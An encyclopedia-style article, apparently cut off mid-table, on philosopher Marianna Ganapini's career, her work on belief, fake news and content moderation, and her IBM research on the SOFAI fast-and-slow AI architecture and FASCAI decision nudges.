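# Marianna Ganapini, philosopher of belief and AI ethics researcher

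## Career, and the move from philosophy of mind to AI ethics

Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini is a philosopher who works on the philosophy of mind, epistemology (the study of knowledge and the grounds of belief) and the ethics of artificial intelligence. She is an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte and faculty director of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a Canadian non-profit. She argues that every belief, however irrational, keeps a minimum of rationality, and that fake news often affects people's imagination before it affects their beliefs. Her research on AI, most of it with co-authors, deals with machines that switch between fast and slow ways of solving problems, and with how AI systems steer people's choices. It also includes the System 0 proposal, that AI tools form a layer outside the mind which shapes the material people have to think with before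 they start to reason.

### Education and university posts

Ganapini received her B.A. from the University of Florence in 2004, spent 2007–2008 as a visiting student at Georgetown University, and then moved to Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore for her Ph.D. Sources differ on whether she also has a doctorate from Florence. The CV at the end of her Johns Hopkins dissertation lists one, but the staff page of her later employer, Union College's *Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini*, lists a B.A. and an M.A. from Florence and a doctorate only from Johns Hopkins.

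Ganapini wrote her dissertation, *Reasoning, Belief and the Quest for Truth* (May 2017), under the philosopher Steven Gross. In it she asks why people cannot come to believe something simply because they want to. By then she had written two articles, one on philosophy of language and one on metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true). She settled in neither field, which fits her later recollection that she narrowed her interests only as the doctoral programme went on. She also taught philosophy and expository writing at Johns Hopkins, and in 2014 she won a Sachs Fellowship, which supports students finishing their dissertations.

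Ganapini joined Union College, in New York State, as an assistant professor in autumn 2017. She still held that rank in 2021 and later became an associate professor.

Ganapini now works at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, though Union also lists her as an associate professor, on leave for 2025–2026. The clearest evidence is UNC Charlotte's announcement of its 2026 research fellowships, *CHESS Faculty Named Gambrell Fellows*, which lists her as associate professor of philosophy and a joint faculty member of the School of Data Science. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* also gave Charlotte as her affiliation in November 2025. It is less certain whether she has formally given up the Union post, since Union's entry covers only the year of leave.

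The Charlotte fellowship is for a joint project with Helen Davies, who teaches English, and Sijia Qian of the School of Data Science. They are studying AI and digital literacy in the Charlotte region, including how AI affects the local environment and how well the public understands its benefits and pitfalls.

### From fake news to AI

Ganapini's first dated step towards AI ethics is an October 2018 blog post, *Fake News and Imagined Narratives*. In it she argued that people who put out fake news mostly aim to make their audience imagine a story that fits its existing views. She did not mention AI, but her examples include trolls' campaigns on social media, and she thought that fake news appeals to particular groups and eventually creates an echo chamber.

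By 2021 disinformation had become a large part of her work. According to *Marianna B. Ganapini*, a DataEthics4All profile that accompanied an award that year, she was teaching the ethics of social media, disinformation and conspiracy theories at Union and researching disinformation for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first paper from her work with IBM came out the same year. Within about three years she had gone from a philosophical question about what fake news does to its audience to a post at an AI ethics organisation and research with an AI laboratory.

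In *Ethical Control and Trust with Marianna B. Ganapini*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Pondering AI, Ganapini told the host, Kimberly Nevala, what drew her to philosophy of mind and how that led to applied AI ethics. She said she had started out loving all of philosophy, including its history and ethics. At Johns Hopkins, she found that she most liked the questions it shares with psychology and cognitive science, about how people think and why they sometimes think so weirdly. This led her to AI, she explained, because it raises the same questions about a new kind of thing, including whether it thinks, understands, or is conscious.

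This explains why AI would interest a philosopher of mind, but it leaves out fake news and how she came to join the institute or the IBM project. She was also recalling her path in reply to a question that assumed one interest had led to the other. The dated record suggests a second, more practical route through disinformation. The two are easy to reconcile, because someone who studies why people think weirdly has an obvious reason to look at what they read online.

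### The Montreal AI Ethics Institute

Abhishek Gupta and Renjie Butalid founded the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in 2018. Its *About* page gives its purpose as "democratizing AI ethics literacy". The institute publishes a fortnightly newsletter, a plain-language dictionary of AI terms and a series of long reports on the state of the field, and it responds to public consultations. Ganapini was faculty director there while still an assistant professor at Union, and she also held the title of instructional designer. In 2021 her tasks were to curate the *State of AI Ethics Report*, design curricula and carry out the disinformation research.

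The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published six volumes of the report between June 2020 and February 2022, three of them in 2021, and then none until November 2025. Gupta died in September 2024, and Butalid, who had returned that year to lead the institute, revived the series with Connor Wright and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia as co-editors. Ganapini wrote one of the forewords to the revived report but was not one of its editors.

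In that foreword, published in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025), Ganapini briefly explains what she thinks AI ethics is for. She describes a stalemate between enthusiasts, who see AI as a source of productivity and treat ethics as a hindrance, and sceptics, who see mainly harms. She argues that if ethics only ever means restraint, companies will either resent it or conclude that AI is too risky to adopt. To resolve the stalemate, she proposes asking which human capabilities each system will expand, and for whom.

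The argument rests on what she calls a "capability-erosion feedback loop", in which using AI weakens the abilities people need for AI to remain valuable to them. She gives three examples. Workers can lose both their income and their skills to automation if nothing replaces their jobs. People who hand their thinking to AI systems become worse at judging the output and spotting its errors, and so depend on the systems more. The third example is psychological. AI systems choose what people watch and buy, and start to write and paint better than they do, but Ganapini does not say what people lose as a result.

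The second of these is the most convincing as a loop, because each turn makes the next more likely. Her conclusion for business is less convincing. She holds that AI must improve people's lives to last, and that companies that build for this will see better returns. That may well be true of the industry over decades, but a single company can profit from dependent customers for a long time before any loss of skill hurts it, and those customers may be the last to leave. Her practical proposals do not depend on the commercial argument. She wants buyers of AI to require that a system trains its users, evaluators to track wellbeing, and designers to build interfaces that exercise people's judgement.

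The eighth volume of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* appeared on 10 November 2026, edited by Butalid and Wright. Ganapini still appears to be faculty director, since her UNC Charlotte staff profile, *Marianna B. Ganapini*, listed the post as current in September 2026.

### IBM, audits, standards and consulting

Ganapini worked with IBM under an agreement between Union College and IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. According to ForHumanity's *Marianna Ganapini*, a biography from her years as an assistant professor, she served as technical coordinator and researcher while keeping her professorship at Union. Her research was part of "Thinking Fast and Slow in AI", a project led by the IBM computer scientist Francesca Rossi. A later biography, Argumenta's *Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini*, also lists metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, as a subject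 of the collaboration.

Ganapini has a second connection to IBM through the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab, a joint venture of the company and the University of Notre Dame. She won an award in one of the lab's calls for proposals, and by the 2024 interview Pondering AI was introducing her as a visiting scholar there. Both connections are relevant to judging how independent her AI research is of industry. She has also had other backing, including an award from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for online courses in responsible AI.

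Several of her other roles involve independent checks on AI systems. She has been a fellow of ForHumanity, a non-profit that develops audits of AI systems by people who did not build them. In 2021 she was also working with Z-Inspection, a process for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. She is also one of five people credited with the front matter, including a message from the chairs, of the proceedings of the 2024 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (Das, Green and colleagues, 2024), a sign of her academic standing in the field. Two large computing associations run the conference jointly.

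She is also a member of ISO, the international standards organisation, and of CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint committee in which Europe's standards bodies draft technical standards for AI. Companies can use such standards to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much Ganapini has contributed, because the Montreal institute and UNC Charlotte both mention the membership in almost identical words and neither names a standard or a working group.

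Ganapini co-founded LogicaNow, which began as a start-up in instructional design and became a consultancy on responsible AI and AI governance, selling both training and advice. In the 2024 interview she, then its chief executive, said its clients were mostly large organisations, more of them European than American, and most likely to be in banking or telecommunications. Some already had a general course on AI ethics and wanted separate teaching for engineers, personnel staff and business managers, who need the subject for different reasons.

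Ganapini said that organisations' awareness of AI ethics had grown since 2019 and jumped with ChatGPT and the AI Act, but she warned that her sample was skewed because the people who come to her are already worried. She thought it was harder to get organisations to spend money on AI ethics than to make them aware of it. A company can quantify the fines and lawsuits it avoids, but the other benefits of ethics work remain vague. She was then working on a project about how to measure the return.

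The consultancy also offers a tool called the AI Risk Compass. Ganapini developed it with Enrico Panai and credits its framework to him. She compares it to a thermometer, since it measures how much an organisation does not know or control about a system, and a high reading is a reason to call a specialist. It does not show what harm to expect or what to do about it. Designers and engineers can use the tool without training in ethics, but she insists that they should not do the ethical analysis themselves. She recommends leaving that to a committee with real powers that includes ethicists, anthropologists and sociologists as well as computer scientists. She concedes that ethicists have no agreed qualification equivalent to a doctor's medical degree.

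### Functional role, System 1 and System 2, and metacognition

The functional role of a mental state is what the state responds to and what it brings about. As Ganapini explains in the dissertation, philosophers and cognitive scientists use functional role to sort mental states into types, looking "upstream" at the inputs a state is sensitive to and "downstream" at its usual consequences. Someone who believes that it is raining has probably heard it on the roof and will take an umbrella, whereas someone who imagines rain can do so under a clear sky and will leave the umbrella at home. Both states are about rain, so their content alone does not distinguish them.

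The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the names System 1, for fast, intuitive thinking, and System 2, for slow, deliberate thinking. People use System 1 to recognise a friend's face and System 2 to fill in a tax form. Ganapini told Pondering AI that people have, in a sense, two minds, and usually rely on the fast one, which is useful but biased and therefore open to exploitation. These "two minds" are ways of thinking and need not correspond to separate parts of the brain.

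Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. A student might write down a quick answer in an exam, feel unsure of it and decide to work through the problem again. The doubt is monitoring, and the decision to spend more time is control. In terms of the two systems, the student doubts a System 1 answer and uses System 2 to reconsider it.

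## What counts as a belief, and why people share absurd stories

### Why nobody can believe at will

Ganapini's dissertation opens with a demon who promises to make you happy forever if you believe that Napoleon spent his life in New York City and died there. You could move to New York or recite the claim every morning if the demon asked you to. But you cannot come to believe the claim by deciding to, because you have no evidence that it is true. Ganapini limits the puzzle to beliefs people form consciously, through deliberation, and allows that a wish can cause a belief in other ways.

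A popular explanation starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's claim that belief "aims at truth". Many philosophers take this to mean that belief has a built-in norm that one ought to believe only what is true. Ganapini tries to explain the puzzle without such a norm, using one premise about belief and one about reasoning.

Her first premise is that to believe something is to be disposed to use it as a default premise in reasoning. Someone who believes that the shop closes at six plans the afternoon around that closing time without first asking whether to rely on it. Her second premise is that reasoning has a built-in aim, which is to reach conclusions that sufficient reasons support. These reasons are considerations that really count in favour of a conclusion, and Ganapini holds that they must be true or at least supported by evidence.

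The conclusion follows because a default premise has to serve as a reason later on, and a claim without evidence cannot do this. Anyone reasoning about what to believe therefore has to look for evidence. The demon's reward is an excellent reason to want the belief, but it does not support the claim about Napoleon, so nobody could use that claim to work out where he is buried. Ganapini thinks this limit on our control over our beliefs is part of what makes us able to reason.

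Ganapini's argument depends mostly on her claim about reasons. If a reason has to be true or supported by evidence, reasoning already involves a concern for truth, and a defender of the truth norm could reply that she has only moved the norm from belief to reasoning. But she at least explains why believers should have that concern, which merely stating the norm does not.

### Minimal rationality

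The dissertation describes people who deliberate carefully, but many beliefs form without careful deliberation. Ganapini's *Belief's Minimal Rationality* (2020) is about how irrational a state can be and still count as a belief.

The strictest answer, which Ganapini calls Strong Traditionalism, is that a state is a belief only if it mostly responds to evidence, combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, and leads to action when joined with a suitable desire. If you believe the cat is asleep in the bedroom, you will look for her there, and you will change your mind when you see her in the kitchen. Ganapini grants that many everyday beliefs are rational enough to pass this test, but she objects that it excludes many states we would normally call beliefs. People hold on to opinions after others have proved them wrong, and what they sincerely say is often a poor guide to what they will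 do. Strong Traditionalists have to deny that such states are beliefs.

Lisa Bortolotti and other philosophers, whom Ganapini calls Revisionists, drop these conditions. They treat responding to evidence and guiding action as features of rational beliefs that irrational ones may lack. On their view, a person who sincerely asserts something believes it. Ordinary usage supports their view. In studies across several cultures and languages, people judged what someone believed by what that person sincerely said, even when the person's behaviour suggested otherwise.

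Ganapini objects that Revisionists count too much as belief. Imagining, supposing and accepting are secondary cognitive attitudes, in which people treat something as true without believing it. A child who pretends to be an elephant behaves like one. A lawyer can accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, whatever the evidence, and drop the idea when she goes home. If beliefs can be as cut off from evidence and from the rest of life as these attitudes are, functional role no longer distinguishes belief from them. Sincere assertion doesn't distinguish it either, because an assertion is usually defined as sincere when the speaker believes it. People can also be wrong about what they believe. A strong feeling that something is true may lead a person to accept it, and to say so in good faith, without believing it.

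In her own view, Moderate Traditionalism, beliefs can be incoherent, resist evidence and have no effect on action, but they must meet a standard Ganapini calls minimal rationality. When the believer's mind detects an incoherence, it tries to restore coherence, and a clear failure to do so causes distress. The detection need not be conscious, and the repair can be automatic. Ganapini's blog post about the article adds that a clear attempt at repair is enough. The resulting beliefs may be no more reasonable, since explaining away bad news also restores coherence of a sort.

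She takes an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that a certain street ran north–south, that the railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs as long as he did not consider them together. Once he noticed the conflict, we would expect him to give one up and would find it very strange if he didn't.

The philosopher Andrew Huddleston describes a man called Andrew who seems persuaded that people who clink glasses without looking each other in the eye will have seven years of bad sex. Huddleston classes this as a belief, though a "naughty" one. Andrew has little evidence for the superstition and says he knows it is false. Ganapini concludes that he does not believe it, because he sees the conflict and feels hardly any pressure to resolve it.

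That is an easy case, because Andrew has said the superstition is false. It would be harder to classify someone who says the same but feels uneasy whenever a friend looks away during a toast. The unease could be a sign of belief, or it could be fear without belief, and we cannot tell which from the test.

Much of Ganapini's evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their attitudes conflict. The psychologist Leon Festinger compared this discomfort to hunger because it drives people to reduce it. In one experiment, children thought less of a toy after adults told them they could not play with it. In others, people who had to be hostile to someone came to think worse of that person. People also tend to avoid news that might contradict what they believe.

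Some of this evidence is disputed. Several studies found a "backfire effect", in which people became more certain of a belief after receiving evidence against it, but Ganapini also cites work that casts doubt on the effect. Psychologists disagree about whether dissonance serves to keep people able to act decisively or to protect their self-image. Bortolotti offers a more direct challenge, pointing to experiments in which people did not revise their beliefs even when the error became apparent. Ganapini replies that it is unclear whether the participants accepted that they had made a mistake.

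This is a fair reply, but it shows how hard her view is to refute. People who change their minds, hold their view more firmly or explain the problem away all count as believers, and people who do nothing may not have noticed the conflict. If someone plainly sees the conflict and does not care, Ganapini concludes that the state was never a belief. The toy experiment is also rather indirect evidence, since the change was in how much the children liked the toy.

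In a later chapter, *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, Ganapini renames the view Minimalism and defends it against a newer rival. Grace Helton and Carolina Flores argue that a belief is a state the person is able to revise in light of evidence, even if tiredness or strong emotion gets in the way. Ganapini answers that depression can take away this ability, yet a depressed man who thinks that nobody loves him surely believes it. She adds that children can also revise what they imagine, as when they stop pretending that a banana is a phone once the game is over.

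The chapter also widens incoherence to include anything the person perceives as a conflict, such as loving a friend who likes a political party one detests. Ganapini then lists signs that someone is trying to keep their mind coherent: avoiding unwelcome information, growing more confident when challenged, inventing explanations and keeping conflicting ideas apart. She uses these signs to assess delusions. One woman said that an impostor had replaced her son. When someone pointed out how alike the two looked, she answered that the impostor had different-coloured eyes. This attempt to explain the conflict away suggests that she believed the delusion, though Ganapini does not think that the same verdict will fit all delusions.

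Minimalism gives her a second solution to the Napoleon puzzle. If you adopted a belief for the demon's reward, you would know that you had no evidence for it, and this is the kind of conflict that minds try to avoid. She gives a similar explanation for why it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it".

Ganapini also wrote *Confabulating Reasons* (2020), an article on confabulation, which means giving a false explanation of one's own choices or attitudes without meaning to deceive. She counts such explanations among the signs of belief.

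### Stories that people imagine

Minimalism applies to people who pass on stories that seem too absurd to believe. Ganapini mentions conspiracy theorists who accept both that someone murdered Princess Diana and that she is alive and in hiding. If they see the contradiction and do not mind it, they probably do not believe the stories. But on Ganapini's own account, people can keep conflicting beliefs in separate compartments, so accepting both stories shows little about whether they believe them until they consider the two together.

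She gives a fuller account in *Absurd Stories, Ideologies, and Motivated Cognition*. In her 2018 blog post, she argued that fake news makes people imagine a story, which may then seep into their beliefs without their noticing. In the paper, she argues that imagining can also support beliefs through a kind of argument. Her claim covers only stories that defy common sense, not misinformation that a reasonable person might believe.

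She starts from ordinary fiction. Viewers of the television drama *House of Cards* know that its scheming politicians are invented, but many find the story believable and conclude that real politics is corrupt in much the same way. Ganapini applies this pattern, which she takes from the philosopher Gilbert Plumer's work on novels, to Pizzagate, the false story that Democrats were running a child-sex ring from a pizzeria in Washington:

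1. The story is probably false, but it is credible.
2. If the story is credible, its core message is true: Democrats are not to be trusted.
3. Therefore Democrats are not to be trusted.

People do believe the conclusion these stories support, and it matters to their group. Ganapini hypothesizes that they use such stories to protect their group's core beliefs from inconvenient facts. She imagines a white nationalist who has to come to terms with Barack Obama's two election victories and hears that Obama won only through illegal votes. He does not have to believe this. If it seems possible to him, he can dismiss the victories as an exception and keep his prejudice.

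This argument is circular, because Pizzagate sounds credible mainly to people who already distrust Democrats. Ganapini concedes the circularity in the case of the white nationalist, and answers that the argument draws out intuitions already implicit in the story. Since she is explaining how people reassure themselves, her account can be right even if their reasoning is bad, but they must actually reason this way, and her evidence that they do is indirect. She cites research showing that stories help hold groups together and that fiction can change beliefs, but no study of whether people who share Pizzagate reason in these steps.

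Ganapini doubts that many people who share absurd stories could wholeheartedly believe something so ludicrous, although belief would be the simpler explanation. She compares these stories to religion. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen argues that "religious credence" differs from factual belief in that it guides people mainly in religious settings, responds little to evidence and depends more on special authorities. Ganapini thinks that absurd stories are similar. They have little effect on what people do, they survive any amount of counterevidence, and the people who tell them rarely bother to defend the details. She accepts that some people do believe them, such as people trapped in cults. But she does not take people's word that they believe a story, since they can be wrong about their own beliefs.

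Some people do act on such stories, which is a difficulty for her view. Ganapini acknowledged this in a footnote to the 2018 post, citing Myanmar as one example. Her *Beyond Harm* (2023), a draft paper on content moderation, describes lies on Facebook as key to the violence there against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. This is weaker evidence against her claim than it seems, because rumours about a minority that people already fear may not strike them as absurd, so the claim may not cover the case. She also notes that rioters use rumours to coordinate their attacks, and someone can join an attack without believing the rumour used to organise it.

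Pizzagate is a better test. In December 2016 a man went to the pizzeria with a rifle to look for the captive children, fired it inside, and gave himself up after finding none. He acted as a believer would, and he responded to the evidence. One gunman does not refute Ganapini's claim about most people, and the many others who repeated the story did nothing, which supports her view. If they thought children were captive at a known address, it is hard to see why they only posted about it. But the gunman does not fit her picture of the exceptions very well, since a person can pick up a story online and believe it without being in a cult. Her account offers no way of telling in advance who will come to believe such a story.

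### Sharing as a signal

Even if people only imagine these stories, their willingness to share them and risk looking foolish needs explaining. In "The Signaling Function of Sharing Fake Stories", first published in 2021, Ganapini argued that people share them, especially the blatantly absurd ones, to show where they stand socially and which group they belong to.

The background is costly signalling, a theory from evolutionary biology. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of fitness because a weak bird could not grow one. In *How online misinformation works*, the philosopher Neri Marsili (2025) applies the theory to social media and cites Ganapini's paper as an earlier attempt to do so. He explains that people sometimes say obviously false things because their willingness to damage their own credibility is convincing evidence of loyalty to a group. A sensible remark would not show much loyalty,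 since anyone might make it.

*Why do so few people share fake news?* (Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, 2020) reports four experiments with 3,656 participants, which found that sharing fake news damages a person's reputation in a way that is hard to repair, even when the story suits the audience's politics. So sharers may lose trust even among allies, and must get something else from them in return, possibly acceptance. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's research magazine, describes a project of two field studies and five experiments on the social penalties for not sharing fake news. The first field study covered 51,537 pairs of Twitter users who interacted with each other, and tested whether people who did not share the same fake stories as their connections lost contact with them.

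Marsili's argument is about people's reputation for telling the truth, and he largely sets group loyalty aside, but it still creates a problem for Ganapini. Reposting takes almost no effort and is easy to disown. When an interviewer challenged Donald Trump about made-up crime statistics he had reposted, he answered that it was only a retweet. If sharers can disown a post this easily, they risk less by sharing it, and so prove less about their loyalty. Signalling therefore explains why people defend an absurd story under their own names better than it explains why people merely repost one.

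The signalling account is also in some tension with the Pizzagate argument. A more ridiculous story works better as a signal, but the argument works only if the story seems credible. Both accounts can be right about the same story if it seems credible to the group and ridiculous to everyone else.

### When platforms should remove false posts

In *Beyond Harm*, Ganapini asks what social media companies may do about false posts and distinguishes three levels of moderation. Strong moderation limits the spread of particular content, for instance by removing posts or blocking users. Moderate moderation responds to it with warning labels or fact-checks. Light moderation leaves particular posts alone and changes how the platform works.

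She takes from John Stuart Mill the principle that only preventing harm to others can justify restricting someone's freedom, and sets three conditions for applying it to false posts. First, the post has to cause the harm, which can be hard to establish because distrust of government, for example, might lead people both to refuse vaccines and to read anti-vaccine posts. Second, the harm has to be probable, although a single post rarely does much damage by itself. Third, the risk of harm must not be one that people fairly accept for the sake of shared benefits, as they do when they drive.

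Even when a post meets all three conditions, a platform should consider whether removing it would make things worse, whether the harm is imminent or hard to prevent, and whether someone could address a more direct cause of the harm. If a government requires vaccination, for instance, platforms may have no duty to remove anti-vaccine posts.

Ganapini discusses Twitter's decision on 28 July 2020 to remove a post, reshared by Trump, that falsely claimed there was a cure for COVID-19. People might have stopped wearing masks because they believed the post, or because they took it as a cue for how Trump's supporters should behave. The harm would be the same, so a false post can be dangerous even if nobody believes it. Trump's large audience and authority made harm more likely, and the public gained nothing obvious from the post. She cautiously concludes that Twitter was justified. By her own standards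 it was a close call, because she admits that the effect on behaviour is an empirical question and that the harm was neither imminent nor inevitable.

Most false posts would not meet these conditions. Ganapini addresses those posts by appealing to "cognitive autonomy", the ability to direct one's own reasoning without manipulation. She argues that platforms weaken it by rewarding quick, emotional reactions and are morally required to respond with light moderation. She recommends nudges that prompt people to think. A nudge presents a choice in a way that predictably steers people without removing any option. In one study, participants who first rated the accuracy of a single headline became more than twice as good at telling true headlines from false ones when deciding what to share. Another example is Twitter's prompt to users about to share an article they have not opened.

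The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) had already taken a similar position in its response to the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for content moderation. In *Regulating misinformation online*, Ganapini (2026) reaches a milder conclusion than the draft, which is that companies "may" use lighter measures such as accuracy nudges when there is no clear link to serious harm.

Those nudges should help people who share false stories out of carelessness, but they look less useful for the people Ganapini describes in her other papers. A reminder to think about accuracy will not deter someone who never believed Pizzagate, or who shares it because it is absurd. In a footnote to *Beyond Harm*, she notes that people asked to reflect sometimes hold to their position and invent justifications for it, but she does not say what platforms should do about such people.

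## Research with IBM on fast and slow AI and on nudging

Ganapini's research with IBM was first about a design for AI systems and later about the people who use them. The design, SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), combines programs that answer from experience with programs that reason step by step, and adds a metacognitive part that chooses between them. The SOFAI papers each have about ten authors, most of them computer scientists. Grady Booch and other members of the project published an earlier paper on the idea without her. The latest results are in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), by Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues. According to the paper, Andrea Loreggia, a computer scientist at the University of Brescia, ran the experiments. Ganapini helped to design them, analyse the data and write the article.

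### How SOFAI chooses a solver

A fast solver relies only on past experience, much as a language model relies on its training data. A slow solver searches or reasons through several steps, as a route planner does. The fast solver always answers first, and the metacognitive part then either accepts that answer or calls the slow solver, which never starts by itself.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes three models that the metacognitive part uses to make this choice. The model of self contains the system's past decisions, the rewards they brought, the time and memory each solver used, and the resources that remain. The model of the world covers the tasks, the environment and the actions available to the solvers. The model of others contains the system's knowledge and beliefs about other agents in the same environment.

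The 2021 design has a quick check followed, if necessary, by a more careful one, so that the system does not waste effort on deciding how to decide. In the 2025 version, the metacognitive part goes through these steps:

1. It works out how far to trust the fast solver. It takes the lower of two figures: the solver's confidence in this answer, and the share of its past moves that broke no rule.
2. It accepts the answer if trust is above a set level of risk aversion and the attempt so far is going about as well as earlier ones did at the same point.
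3. If either test fails, it compares the time the slow solver usually needs with the time left. If there is too little time, it accepts the fast answer after all.
4. If there is enough time, it weighs the slow solver's likely benefit against its cost. Occasionally it picks a solver at random instead, so that it keeps trying both.

In the last step, the system calls the slow solver when

*expected reward (slow) − expected reward (fast) ≥ (slow solver's expected time ÷ time left) − r*

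The correction *r* comes from a process called reflection. Between tasks, the system uses only the slow solver to replay some of its recent attempts. If the replays turn out better, *r* is positive and the system calls the slow solver more readily.

This is metacognition in the sense of monitoring and control. The monitoring consists of stored averages and a confidence figure. Taking the lower figure in the first step is sensible because a solver with a bad record then gets little trust, even if it is overconfident.

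### The grid experiments

The team tested SOFAI on grids that it had to cross from a starting square to a goal without being given the goal's position. SOFAI loses 4 points for each move and 50 for breaking a constraint, and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The constraints include forbidden squares and directions. Each move also has a one in ten chance of going astray. The slow solver uses a psychological model of how people choose between options. It alternates between favoring moves that reach the goal quickly and moves that obey the constraints, until one move has built up enough support. It starts with estimates of how good each move is, which come from earlier training on the grid.

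In *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) ran the first version of the experiment on ten 9 × 9 grids, with 1,000 trips on each and no model of others. They compared SOFAI with each solver alone and with two programs that had learned by trial and error, one of which ignored the constraints. SOFAI mostly used the slow solver at first, but after about 450 trips it used the fast one more often. They compared this change to the way people learn a skill such as reading.

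They also found that SOFAI's routes were more "human-like" than the fast solver's. However, the study had no human participants, and the "human" routes came from the same psychological model that SOFAI used as its slow solver, so some resemblance was almost guaranteed.

For the 2025 article, the team ran 500 trips on each of ten grids, with five versions of the fast solver that ranged from completely random to completely predictable. SOFAI did best with a fast solver that moved at random a quarter of the time:

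| System | Average score | Average number of moves | Average time per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | −453 | 12.2 | 1.3 ms |
| Slow solver alone | −208 | 11.5 | 236 ms |
| SOFAI | −122 | 9.4 | 70 ms |

When the fast solver was completely random, SOFAI kept relying on the slow solver and scored about the same as the slow solver alone. A fast solver that never varied its moves could get stuck in a loop. When the team raised risk aversion from the lowest setting to the highest, the number of constraints SOFAI broke per trip fell from 1.75 to 0.94, and the slow solver's share of moves rose from 22 to 34 per cent.

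The researchers liken these results to human adaptability, skill learning and cognitive control. The comparison to cognitive control is rather generous, because they set SOFAI's risk aversion themselves, whereas a person who takes more care in an exam has noticed that the exam matters.

Further runs in the same article are less favourable to SOFAI. With four forbidden directions, as in the main test, the slow solver alone averaged −158, better than SOFAI's best score of −196, though SOFAI took only a third of the time. With three forbidden directions, SOFAI's best setting matched the slow solver (−38 against −40) in about a fifth of the time, but most settings scored worse. The safer conclusion is that SOFAI can get close to the slow solver's quality much faster, provided its fast solver is reasonably good.

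It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from switching between solvers. Inside SOFAI, the fast solver can learn from the slow solver's good moves, but when it works alone it can learn only from its own poor ones. Neither study tested a fast solver that had learned from the slow one and then worked alone. Such a solver might have done nearly as well without any metacognition.

### Planning, and later work on language models

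In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* (2025), Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues tested SOFAI on planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The fast solver was a language model trained on planning problems, and the slow solver was one of two conventional planning programs. The metacognitive part simulated the language model's plan and called the conventional planner if the plan missed any goal and there was time.

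There were six kinds of puzzle, with 100 of each. The language model alone solved 71 per cent and the first conventional planner 76 per cent. Together they solved 84 per cent, in about half the planner's average time. The second planner alone solved every puzzle, in 0.7 seconds on average. The language model, though called the "fast" solver, was slower than this planner. Adding it raised the average time to 2.4 seconds, but also raised the share of plans that were as short as possible from 46 to 76 per cent.

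Simulating a plan is a much better check than asking a solver how confident it is, but many real decisions can't be tested this way. The language model was also built on a 2021 model, so these results are a poor guide to whether current models need a separate planner. The authors recommend keeping the metacognitive part separate in any case, partly because that makes it possible to add or remove solvers.

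Researchers are now asking whether language models can detect when a quick answer is not good enough. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find mixed results and no agreed definition of metacognition. Some studies they cite suggest that better reasoning does not automatically make a model better at recognising its mistakes. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues give metacognition a wider role in *Imagining and building wise machines*, where they argue that wise AI needs strategies such as intellectual humility and seeing other perspectives.

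In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) cites the paper by Booch and others and studies the same problem as SOFAI, which is when to pass a decision from a fast model to a slower one. In the study, small, fast models choose each action in the video game Doom, and a slower model can reason about the choice. In one test, Bailo passed the 30 per cent of decisions in which a fast model was least confident to the slower model. This raised one fast model's accuracy from 56 to 75 per cent. For two others, which were slightly more accurate to begin with, it worked no better than passing on decisions at random, because their confidence was a poor guide to when they were wrong. SOFAI depends on its confidence figure in the same way. Its record of past moves helps to identify a bad solver, but an average cannot show which answers are wrong.

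### FASCAI: nudging people to think fast or slow

The group also applied the scheme to people. *Value-based Fast and Slow AI Nudging* (Ganapini, Fabiano and colleagues, 2023) proposes FASCAI, or Fast and Slow Collaborative AI. In FASCAI, a machine produces a recommendation, and a controller decides whether and how to present it to the person making the decision.

The proposal relies on nudges, which steer people without removing any option. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in 2008, also require that a nudge not significantly change economic incentives. Putting fruit within easy reach in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning chips or doubling their price is not.

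Whether a nudge respects people's autonomy depends partly on how it works. Frightening pictures on cigarette packets use emotion to trigger System 1, while nutrition labels engage System 2 by giving shoppers information to think about. Ganapini and her co-authors accept that System 1 nudges do little for autonomy, since people follow them passively, but point out that people can still refuse. They add a third kind of nudge, which prompts metacognition. For example, when a phone offers a reminder, you have to consider whether you would remember without one.

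FASCAI has five ways of dividing a decision between machine and person. The authors illustrate them with online shopping:

- The machine buys a product by itself.
- The machine puts a product in the basket, and the shopper decides whether to buy it (a System 1 nudge).
- The shopper chooses a product, and the machine suggests an alternative (a System 2 nudge).
- The shopper chooses a product, and the machine asks whether they want to see alternatives (a metacognitive nudge).
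- The shopper buys a product without the machine.

The three nudges differ mainly in when the machine gives its advice. If the advice comes first, people have had no time to form their own view and will probably adopt the machine's. If it comes after they have made their own decision, they can compare the two answers, and Ganapini and her colleagues cite research suggesting that conflicting answers prompt slow thinking. If it comes only on request, people first have to judge how sure they are, and the machine also shows its confidence and past record.

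The controller chooses between the five according to the machine's confidence and whether the machine or the person has done better on similar problems. Suppose a shop manager has to decide how many strawberries to order for Saturday:

| Machine's confidence | Machine has the better record | Manager has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| Low | She decides on an amount, then sees the machine's figure and may change hers (System 2) | She orders alone |
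| Medium | She sees the machine's figure first, then decides (System 1) | She decides on an amount, and the machine asks whether she wants to see its figure (metacognition) |
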